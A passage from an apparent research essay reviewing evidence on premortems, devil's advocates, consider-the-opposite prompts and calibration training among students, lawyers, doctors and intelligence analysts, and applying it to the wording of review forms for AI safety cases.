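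The data are also a problem. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after the researcher Uri Simonsohn presented evidence of "odd statistical patterns" in Sanna's work, and that he had eight retractions by the following January. The eighth retracted paper was on feelings of ease, and its retraction notice calls the data invalid and holds Sanna alone responsible.

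The 2002 paper is not among Sanna's retracted papers. But in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (Replication Index, 2021), the psychologist Uli Schimmack looked at nine effects from Sanna's unretracted papers on this subject, including the 2002 one, and found that all nine were larger than one standard deviation. Other researchers' effects were typically much smaller. Schwarz replied that he had no reason to doubt that the results would replicate, although he had not been present when Sanna ran the experiments.

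Sanna's work draws on an earlier idea, which psychologists call the ease-of-retrieval effect. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for 12 rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had more examples in mind. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies of this kind and found an average correlation of .25 between the number of examples requested and people's judgments. The correlation fell to between .16 and .19 after correction for studies that researchers had probably left unpublished because they found no effect. Feelings of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

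Schimmack reanalysed the same data in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), giving larger studies more weight, and got an average effect close to zero. The largest experiments are consistent with this. Yeager and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect with 1,325 participants. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the assertiveness study with 661 people and did not replicate its result. They also had 343 people identify someone as an eyewitness would and give varying numbers of reasons for their choice. The number of reasons made no difference to their confidence. This finding is more relevant to safety reviews than the one on assertiveness, because an identification can be right or wrong.

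### What people argue matters more than how much

Two preregistered experiments in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) resemble a review form even more closely. In the first, 128 people read six headlines, three real and three fake, and wrote two or six reasons why each headline might be true, or two or six why it might be false. They then rated its credibility from 1 to 9. Writing six reasons felt harder than writing two and took longer (a median of 33 minutes for the whole task, compared with 18), but it had no significant effect on the ratings.

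The side people had to argue did matter. Those who wrote reasons for the headlines gave them an average rating of 4.9, and those who wrote reasons against gave them 3.7. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how well they told real headlines from fake ones. People seem to have shifted their ratings towards the side they had just argued, by a similar amount for real and fake headlines. The researchers suspect that some participants thought their ratings were supposed to match their reasons.

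The discrimination test was hard because the researchers deliberately chose headlines that were difficult to tell apart. Also, no group rated the headlines without writing anything, so the difference could come from the supporting reasons, the opposing reasons or both. Even so, a safety team that asks every reviewer for objections should expect lower ratings whether or not the objections are any good.

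A long list of compulsory objections is therefore unlikely to make reviewers complacent, as Sanna and colleagues feared it would. The better argument against it is that it takes time and there is little sign that the extra objections improve estimates. They may still help reviewers find things to fix, which is the main purpose of a premortem.

### Premortems

A premortem starts with a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. The members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are listed. The project manager then looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. A team reviewing a safety case could do the same by assuming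 that the system has caused serious harm a year after its release.

A premortem differs from asking what might go wrong because people pretend the failure is certain. Klein supports this approach with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which he says showed that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that this overstates the result. People produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly occurred, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were.

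Other experiments show that premortems lower confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then suggested solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar fall in 53 students' confidence in a university's plan for a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded and those who did an unrelated task.

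Neither experiment shows that the lower confidence was more accurate. In each, researchers measured students' confidence in a single plan but didn't compare it with how well the plan would have worked. To find out whether a premortem lowers confidence more for bad plans than for good ones, researchers would need to test it on both.

The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both.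 The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying the unexpected problems that had occurred in it.

This is a real advantage, but finding more true problems doesn't necessarily make a team's estimate of the probability of success more accurate. A team that lists more risks will tend to identify more of the real ones, but it may also list more that never materialise. The researchers had also picked a project that had run into trouble. On a project that went smoothly, a premortem team would have had no hidden problems to find, but could still have invented some.

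Advice on premortems often omits this distinction. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, gives the example of a team that feels 90% sure of success, finds ten plausible and serious risks in a premortem, and may then drop to 70%. Its guide treats some reduction as unavoidable. But a capable team that assumes failure could probably list ten serious risks for almost any ambitious project, including those that succeed. The list should lower the team's confidence only if it is worse than the list they would have written for a project that was going to succeed.

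People may also choose convenient reasons for failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem lowered their confidence, particularly compared with imagining success. But it also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. An AI developer doing a premortem on its own safety case might similarly write about malicious users and overlook the possibility that its tests were too easy.

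### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software project said during the premortem that the algorithms would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem helped by making it acceptable to voice an objection someone already had, rather than by prompting a new one.

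Appointing a devil's advocate also makes it acceptable to disagree, but the advocate has to object whether or not she believes the objection, so her colleagues learn nothing from the mere fact that she objected. Suppose that 60% of the safety arguments a company considers are sound. If a devil's advocate objects to all of them, an argument she objects to still has a 60% chance of being sound. A sincere reviewer's verdict is informative even before he gives his reasons. He might object to 70% of the flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 arguments, he would object to 28 flawed ones and 12 sound ones, so an argument he objects to has a 30% chance of being sound. He would accept 12 flawed ones and 48 sound ones, so an argument he accepts has an 80% chance of being sound.

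The figures are invented, and a real dissenter could be much less reliable. A sincere dissenter who objects to 70% of sound arguments as well as 70% of flawed ones is as uninformative as the devil's advocate. Colleagues can only tell whether a dissenter is reliable if they record who objected to what and how each objection turned out.

Sincere dissent also depends on people being willing to speak. If the reviewer in the example keeps half of his objections to himself, regardless of whether they are right, the objections he does raise are as strong evidence as before. But the chance that an argument he doesn't object to is sound falls from 80% to 67.5%. This is a good reason to collect objections privately. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends having people write their views anonymously and at the same time, before any discussion, so that nobody can defer to the most senior person.

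A devil's advocate can still be very useful when others can check what she says. If she shows that the developer accidentally trained the model on the test questions, it doesn't matter whether she was only playing a part. Many objections to safety arguments are harder to settle, such as the claim that the test tasks don't resemble real work. Her colleagues then have to judge how serious the objection is, and the volunteers in the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues seem to have ignored even the contrary reasons they wrote themselves. An AI system instructed to attack every argument presents the same difficulty.

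Assigning the role may also affect the advocate's own judgment. In the headline experiment, people's ratings followed the side they had been told to argue. A company should probably not give a probability estimate from someone who has spent a week attacking a safety case the same weight as estimates from other reviewers.

### Averaging two estimates

A critique can supplement the original judgment instead of replacing it. In 2009, Herzog and Hertwig proposed that people make one estimate, make a second on the assumption that the first was wrong, and average the two. This can help because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

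Suppose a reviewer has to estimate how many of 100 hacking tasks a new model will solve. She first assumes that it is only slightly better than the previous model and estimates 30. Then she assumes instead that it is much better and estimates 60. If the true number is 40, her estimates are off by 10 and 20. Their average, 45, is off by only 5, so the second estimate improved the result even though it was worse than the first.

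Averaging doesn't always help. When the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, the average is closer than the first estimate only if the second error is less than three times the first. If the reviewer had said 75 the second time, the average would have been 52.5, which is further from 40 than her original 30. And if the true number is 20, both of her estimates are too high and averaging makes her estimate worse. The instruction to change assumptions matters because someone who just guesses again is likely to repeat the same mistake.

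Averaging is less straightforward when the question is whether an argument is sound. The outcome is either 1 or 0, so two probabilities can never fall on opposite sides of it, and any benefit has to appear over many judgments. If 60 out of 100 arguments are sound and a reviewer first rates every one 0.85 and later rates every one 0.45, her Brier scores are 0.3025 and 0.2625. Averaging her ratings to 0.65 gives a score of 0.2425, which is better than either, but it still lowers all her first ratings by the same amount.

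If the reviewer's second look is selective, averaging can discard some of what she learned from it. In the earlier example, the selective critique produced ratings of 0.80 for the sound arguments and 0.30 for the flawed ones, with a Brier score of 0.06. Averaging these with her original 0.85 gives 0.825 and 0.575, and the score worsens to about 0.15. Averaging is therefore a sensible precaution when nobody knows how good the critiques are, but not once her second estimates have proved reliably better.

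### Wording a review form

A form could ask for the one or two strongest objections and leave room for more. It should also let reviewers say that they looked for a serious flaw and didn't find one. If every reviewer has to list three objections, a sound argument and a flawed one will both get three, and readers will have to work out which objections the reviewer believes. For the same reason, nobody should lower an estimate just because the list of objections is long.

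A team that mainly wants to find problems to fix has more reason to ask for a long list, and a premortem is a reasonable way to get one. The team should do this separately from estimating whether the argument holds. When developers take part, the team could use the form to ask for at least one cause of failure within the developers' control, to counter the tendency that Gandhi and colleagues found.

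Reviewers should give a probability before writing their objections and another one afterwards. An analyst can then average the two numbers or later check which was more accurate. Reviewers may stick too closely to their first number, so it may be worth leaving the first question off a random selection of forms to see whether the final estimates differ. Reviewers should give the second probability before they see the developer's reply, so that an analyst can tell how much the reply changed their minds. In the study of the lockdown plan, confidence recovered once people had thought of solutions, and a reply might have a similar effect. The Behavioural Insights Team also suggests asking "How sure are you?" instead of "Are you sure?", because people at work tend to feel that they are supposed to answer yes to the latter.

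The objections should come first from people who had no part in writing the safety argument and who haven't seen each other's answers. If none of them objects, the organisation can appoint a devil's advocate to look for flaws that others can check. The form should record that the devil's advocate was assigned the role, so that later readers don't assume the objections came from someone who was worried.

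## Experiments with professionals

People who judge safety arguments for a living have more at stake than students answering trivia questions, and usually know more about the subject. This could change how well self-critique works, since expertise might help them think of better objections or explain objections away. Researchers have tried similar procedures with car experts, lawyers, medical students, intelligence analysts and political experts. The results are mostly disappointing, though the studies measured different things. Only the study with lawyers compared professionals' confidence with what later happened in real cases.

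### Car experts

The clearest success is in reducing anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just considered. A developer's risk estimate is such an anchor for a safety reviewer who sees it before forming her own.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), a man took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car experts, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, at their workplaces. He told them that his girlfriend had dented it and that he wasn't sure it was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 5,000 marks, or in half the cases about 2,800, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. He first told the other half that a friend of his disagreed with the price, and asked them for arguments against that price.

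| Average estimate (marks) | After hearing 5,000 | After hearing 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Arguments against the price | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

Giving arguments reduced the gap by two thirds. This was a statistically significant reduction, even with only 15 experts in each group.

The experiment measured how far a suggestion moved people's estimates. It didn't measure their confidence, and it is hard to say whether their estimates became more accurate. An independent expert thought that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. The arguments brought both groups' averages closer to 3,300, but they moved the average of the experts who had heard the high price further from 4,500, from 937 marks below it to 1,370 below.

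The friend's opinion is also a problem, because everyone who gave arguments had just heard it and it pointed the same way as those arguments. That alone could have weakened the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues considered a related worry, that the question only made it polite to contradict a customer. They replied that the arguments also reduced the influence of the low price, which nobody would mind contradicting.

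Their second experiment did not involve the friend, and its result was less encouraging. They showed 31 students a supposedly random number, 20% or 80%, and asked for the probability that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election. Some students first listed three arguments that he would win, some listed three that he wouldn't, and some listed none. The students also answered a similar question about the opposition leader. Listing arguments moved the estimates in the direction the arguments supported, whichever number the students had seen. But it did not significantly change the gap between estimates made after seeing 80% and those made after seeing 20%.

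Arguments seem to move an estimate toward the conclusion they support. They seemed to correct anchoring in the car experiment because they always supported a value further from the anchor. If a developer tells a reviewer that a safety argument is 95% likely to hold, listing objections will probably lower her estimate, which is an improvement only if 95% is too high. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment.

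### Lawyers

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied 481 American lawyers. Each lawyer chose a real case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and gave the probability of achieving it or better. The researchers randomly chose some lawyers to give reasons why they might fail before stating this probability. In the final sample, 212 lawyers had this instruction and 269 did not. The researchers later phoned to ask how each case had ended.

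The lawyers' confidence averaged 64.3%, but they met their goals in 56.8% of cases, so they were overconfident by 7.5 percentage points. Average confidence was the same whether or not they were asked for reasons, and calibration was much the same. Calibration differed only among lawyers who put their chances below about 45%, where those who hadn't given reasons were clearly underconfident and those who had were not. But this was one of six ranges that the researchers examined, and it contained only 65 lawyers.

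The most confident lawyers still met their goals more often than the least confident, but not nearly as often as they expected to. Lawyers in the lowest confidence range met their goals 48% of the time, while those who were 86% to 100% confident did so 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The same press release quotes Elizabeth Loftus, one of the researchers, as saying that more confident lawyers were more likely to fall short of their goals, but the figures suggest the opposite.

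This result may be consistent with the laboratory findings. Given how much the lawyers' answers varied, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −3.7 to 3.7 points. Asking for contrary reasons in the laboratory lowered average confidence by less than that, so the study could have missed a similar effect. The laboratory tasks also helped mostly when people switched to the right answer, whereas the lawyers had already set their goals and could improve only by changing their stated confidence.

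Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suspect that the lawyers' personal investment made them resistant. In earlier experiments, thinking about the weaknesses of one's own case had reduced bias, but those participants were arguing simulated disputes. The lawyers had real clients and a professional need to seem confident. When asked for reasons to expect failure, eighteen gave none. Among all the lawyers who gave reasons, including some who gave them only after stating their confidence, 3.2% named the skill, preparation or experience of a lawyer on either side as their first reason. Far more blamed the facts of the case or an unpredictable judge or jury, much as people doing premortems tend to blame things outside their control.

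Spamann (2024) points out that lawyers choose which side to work for, so comparing them with each other can't show that having a client causes the bias. But Spamann also describes experiments in which researchers randomly assigned students to one side of a dispute, and the students tended to overestimate the strength of that side. Being given a role is enough to bias people, even without years of commitment or a large fee.

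Experience did not reduce the lawyers' overconfidence. Those with more than ten years in practice were 63% confident and met their goals 55% of the time, compared with 65% and 57% for the others. Lawyers eventually find out how their cases end, but some seem to have forgotten what they predicted. When the researchers phoned, 66% said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had. Two thirds of those who fell short were pleased with the result. Lawyers who forget their predictions can't learn much from being wrong, which is a good reason for safety reviewers to write theirs down.

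### Doctors

The Behavioural Insights Team describes overconfidence among nine physicians who made more than 1,500 judgments about whether patients had pneumonia. When they were 80% sure that a patient had it, they were right only about 20% of the time. US weather forecasters do much better, which the team attributes to faster feedback. That is probably part of the reason, but the physicians may also have given high probabilities because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. If so, they were putting caution into their estimates instead of into the decision about whether to order an X-ray.

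Medical teachers have tried to reduce such errors with cognitive forcing strategies, in which doctors learn to notice situations that invite a particular bias and then check for it. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases. These were ending the search after finding one diagnosis and choosing a common disease because it comes to mind easily. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead.

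More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed six test cases in a computer examination. Two of the cases had a second problem that a student might miss, such as a dislocated finger in a patient with a broken hand, and 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis. Two more cases had only one correct diagnosis, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second one. In the last two cases, the correct diagnosis was uncommon, and 45% of each group found it. None of these differences was significant. The researchers measured accuracy but not confidence.

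The cases with only one diagnosis are the most useful part of the design. They showed that students in both groups were at least as ready to find a second problem where there was none as where there was one. Without these cases, a high rate of second diagnoses would have looked like careful work. Safety reviewers could also report flaws that don't exist, and nobody would notice unless some of the arguments they reviewed were sound.

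One weakness of the trial is that the researchers trained the first eight groups of students to come through the department and used the next three for comparison, instead of assigning students at random. They could also have missed a modest benefit, because they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. Finally, the participants were students. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors might gain more from the training because they rely more on quick recognition, while beginners already reason slowly and deliberately.

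Slowing down may not help either. Sherbino and colleagues mention their own study of candidates in a Canadian medical licensing examination, in which slower diagnoses were less accurate. People take longer over cases that confuse them, so this doesn't show that thinking longer does harm, but it also doesn't support the idea that longer reviews are better. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce diagnostic errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. If the same is true of safety reviews, reviewers would learn more from studying how earlier evaluations went wrong than from a list of biases.

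*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2017), a broader review with seemingly much more positive results, covers 87 studies of attempts to reduce bias, of which 60 (69%) were at least partially successful. Thirty-six used cognitive strategies such as consider-the-opposite, and 33 used technological ones such as visual aids. Only 13 of the 87 tried to improve the judgment of health professionals. The others dealt with the general public, and the biases most often targeted were excessive optimism about one's own health risks and sensitivity to how a choice is worded.

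A count of successes measures how often an intervention had an effect, but not how large the effect was. A study counts as one success whether the intervention reduced overconfidence by one point or by twenty. A study that measured five outcomes and found an improvement in one also counts as one success.

Even a useless technique can build up a good record this way. Suppose researchers run 100 studies of such a technique, each with five independent outcomes, and each outcome has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. Each study then has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one lucky result, so about 23 studies will be "partially successful". If journals publish all of these but only 10 of the 77 failures, a reviewer will find 33 studies, 70% of them successful. Many of the successes in the real studies are probably genuine, but readers can't conclude that from the 69% alone.

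Counting can also hide a real benefit, because small studies often fail to detect one. The trial by Sherbino and colleagues would count as a failure even if the seminar had truly raised accuracy by five points. An effect size, such as the average change in percentage points with a margin of error, avoids both problems.

### Intelligence analysts

Richards Heuer of the CIA designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), one of the best-known techniques in intelligence work, to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. She then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

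ACH scores an explanation only by the evidence against it, which can lead to strange results. For example, it ranks explanation B above explanation A when four pieces of evidence strongly support A and one strongly conflicts with it, while B has no real support and conflicts mildly with one piece.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation either to take half a day of training in ACH and then use it, or to work however they liked. The analysts then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They could calculate the correct probabilities from this information, and the man had a 46% chance of belonging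 to the most likely tribe.

Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH (36%) chose this tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Neither figure is much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Only three of the ACH analysts took account of the size of the tribes, which ACH doesn't cover, compared with 13 of the others. The ACH analysts also applied their scoring rules less consistently, and only five of them followed the instruction to count only the evidence against each tribe. Dhami and colleagues think ignoring this instruction was sensible, since following it throws away relevant information.

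The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. On average, each probability was 26 percentage points from the correct value with ACH and 21 without it. Both differences could be due to chance. The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts who used it were much better at recognising which evidence was informative. But among the analysts who used ACH, those who were best at this gave no more accurate probabilities than the rest.

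A statistical correction worked better than the training. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they summed to 100% reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. The correction requires no self-critique, and someone else can apply it after the analyst has finished.

This was a demanding comparison for ACH, because the control group also had to consider all four tribes and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The trial is therefore better evidence about the value of Heuer's grid than about the value of considering alternatives. Analysts who already have a complete list of possibilities may gain little from a technique for remembering them.

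Two other trials also found no benefit from ACH. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that breaks a probability calculation into steps, and neither improved accuracy. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH in an experiment where 227 people received evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work.

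Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a research review written for a library of thinking tools, describes a 2025 experiment by Otzipka in which 222 law students assessed an ambiguous homicide investigation. Using ACH made the students more confident in their conclusions about the suspect's guilt, with no sign that it made those conclusions less biased. Filling in a grid may feel like checking an answer, and a safety team could easily mistake a long, tidy table of objections and replies for a real check on a proposal.

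Intelligence analysts may also be less overconfident than other professionals to begin with. In 1,514 real forecasts by a strategic intelligence unit, the analysts were well calibrated overall and tended to err towards underconfidence.

### Political experts

Considering more possibilities can also cause errors. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises in which political experts imagined different ways that events might unfold. As they imagined more possibilities, they gave higher probabilities, until the total came to more than 100%, which is impossible when only one of the outcomes can happen. The intelligence analysts made the same error, with totals of 154% and 177%.

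This could easily happen in a safety review. A reviewer might give an argument an 85% chance of holding, which leaves a 15% chance of failure. If she then thinks of five mutually exclusive ways it could fail and gives each an 8% chance, the total chance of failure is 40%. Her estimate that the argument holds has fallen from 85% to 60% without any new evidence.

The 60% could be right, since her original 15% may have been too low because she hadn't thought of some of the problems. But each problem may also have seemed more likely because she was concentrating on it. To check, she could give the same attention to the ways the argument could hold. If these still come to 85%, her total is 125%, and scaling everything down to 100% would give the argument a 68% chance of holding. Her numbers would then be consistent, but she still wouldn't know which of the two lists she had exaggerated.

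### Feedback, clear alternatives and personal stakes

No experiment has varied the main differences between these professions one at a time, so any explanation of why self-critique helped some people and not others is partly guesswork. Three differences seem important.

People who get quick, clear feedback are better at judging how much an objection should count. Car dealers presumably find out what their cars sell for, while lawyers wait months for a result and then misremember what they wanted. AI safety researchers get even worse feedback than lawyers when they judge a whole system, but they can get good feedback on smaller questions. For example, they can predict whether a model will pass a test, or whether a monitor will catch a planted attack, and find out within days. Forecasters have improved with training on questions of this kind, but skill at answering them may not carry over to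 judging a whole system.

It also helps to have a clear alternative. "The price is too high" gives a mechanic something definite to argue for, whereas a lawyer's "I might lose" covers many possibilities. AI safety researchers sometimes have equally clear alternatives. If a model fails a test of its ability to deceive, it may lack the ability, or the researchers may have given it poor instructions, which they can check by repeating the test with better ones. But "Something in this safety case is wrong" is as vague as "I might lose." A clear alternative is also not enough by itself, since the intelligence analysts had four and still did badly.

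The evidence on personal stakes is stronger, because the experiments Spamann describes assigned people to sides at random. Researchers who work for an AI developer resemble the lawyers. Their employer wants a particular result, they have put months into the work, and they can often make success more likely, which may lead them to overrate their control. An outside reviewer with nothing to gain from a release is more like the mechanic looking at a stranger's car. But outside reviewers can have stakes too, such as a reputation for finding problems or a favourite method.

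## How long the benefit of training lasts

A form that prompts a reviewer to list objections only has to influence her for the few minutes before she writes down a probability, and she can use it again at the next review. The one-session experiments by Koriat and colleagues worked this way. Training should have a longer effect, so that a reviewer who takes a course in March still judges better in June, on a different kind of argument and without being reminded of the course. A good test of training therefore needs a delay and unfamiliar material, and ideally the participants shouldn't know they are being tested.

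### Practice with feedback

The most direct training against overconfidence is to show people how often they were right at each level of confidence. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people give 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

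The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Perhaps people had mostly learned to lower all their confidence ratings by a fixed amount. People can learn this habit from one round of feedback, but it makes calibration worse on questions where they are already underconfident.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found a case of this partly by luck. Seventy Canadian analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course that included several calibration tests with feedback and taught them to do a premortem on each answer. Before and after the course, they answered two kinds of questions about city populations. They judged whether statements were true or false and said how confident they were, and they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right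 number.

The analysts' ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. But on the true-or-false statements they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved a lot on one format were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general, instead of teaching them when to be confident. They point out that if they had tested only the ranges, the course would have looked highly effective. They had no untrained group for comparison. Most analysts took the second test within five days, so even the general drop in confidence may not have lasted.

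*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, provides some evidence over a longer period. The researchers had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. The researchers call the study exploratory, and the students could also learn from the football results as they came in.

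### Games and videos

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether the effects of a single training session could last for months. They randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. The video explained three biases, showed them acted out and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. Players of the game faced situations that tend to produce the same biases, received feedback on how biased their choices had been and were given practice questions.

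The training covered six biases, but overconfidence was not one of them. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for existing beliefs), the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances). The second covered anchoring, projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and over-reliance on representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). Reducing confirmation bias and anchoring would be useful in a safety review, but a reviewer could improve on both and still state probabilities that are too high.

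The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their level before training.

| Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment (8 weeks) | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment (12 weeks) | 26% | 19% |

The game lost about a quarter of its effect in two or three months, though the loss varied by bias. Its effect on confirmation bias fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.58 in eight weeks, while its effect on anchoring fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 in twelve weeks.

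In the first experiment, people who watched the video improved from 35 to 69 out of 100 on a quiz about recognising biases. Over the next eight weeks their quiz scores fell to 51, but their bias scores hardly changed. People who played the game scored only 59 on the quiz straight after training, yet they were less biased than the video group. A quiz at the end of a course is therefore a poor test of whether the course has improved people's judgment.

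The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no untrained group. People took three versions of the same tests, so practice could account for part of the improvement. Practice can't easily explain why the game usually worked better than the video, since both groups had the same amount. Players also improved on three forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught, which is a modest kind of transfer. But they were still answering a researcher's questions about bias, and may have remembered what the researcher wanted.

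### A test the students didn't know about

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) removed that hint. The researchers offered the game about confirmation bias to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who signed up for sessions over 20 days. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular classes. The syllabus didn't mention the case, different staff ran the class and the game, and nobody told the students the two were connected.

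In the case, the student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a large but certain cost. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather, so withdrawing is the right choice. But students can see this clearly only by comparing a graph of races with engine failures to a separate graph of races without them.

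Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. Those who had played made this mistake 13.4 percentage points less often, a relative reduction of about 19%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 29%, which doesn't match these figures.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Among students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played between 43 and 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups and took this as a sign that the effect had not faded. But the later group's rate isn't clearly different from the untrained students' 72.2% either. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −6 to 24 points, so after six weeks the benefit could have been as large as it was at first or gone altogether.

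The students also chose their own session dates, so the better decision makers may have signed up earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game could have caused this. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48% of trained students and 73% of untrained students chose to race.

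Trained students were less confident in their decisions, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale from 50% to 100%, or roughly 3.6 percentage points. More of them were also right, so they were less overconfident. They were still overconfident, because only 41% chose correctly and the lowest confidence they could report was 50%. But this was a single problem that misleads most people, so it is a poor guide to their general overconfidence.

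A more serious limitation is that the cautious choice was the right one in this case. If the game had only made students more cautious, they would have done better here and worse on a case where the team should race. Sellier and colleagues argue against this explanation because differences in confidence did not account for the effect. But confidence in a decision is different from willingness to take risks. A second case where racing was the right choice would have shown which explanation was correct, as the patients with only one diagnosis did in the medical trial by Sherbino and colleagues.

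The students' written justifications suggest that the game worked differently from a request for objections. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). They may have written these arguments after deciding, to justify their choice. If not, the training helped mainly by making students less eager to build a case for their first idea, and adding a box for objections to a review form might not have that effect.

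*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used the same racing case in the training itself. The 40-minute training reduced confirmation bias in students and in professionals who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The professionals took both tests and the training in one conference session, so the experiment is evidence that experts can benefit, but it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

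### Forecasters over a whole season

The strongest evidence that brief training can improve probability judgments for months comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed the project's four seasons in *Developing expert political judgment*. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either less than an hour of training or none. Both groups then spent about nine months forecasting events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

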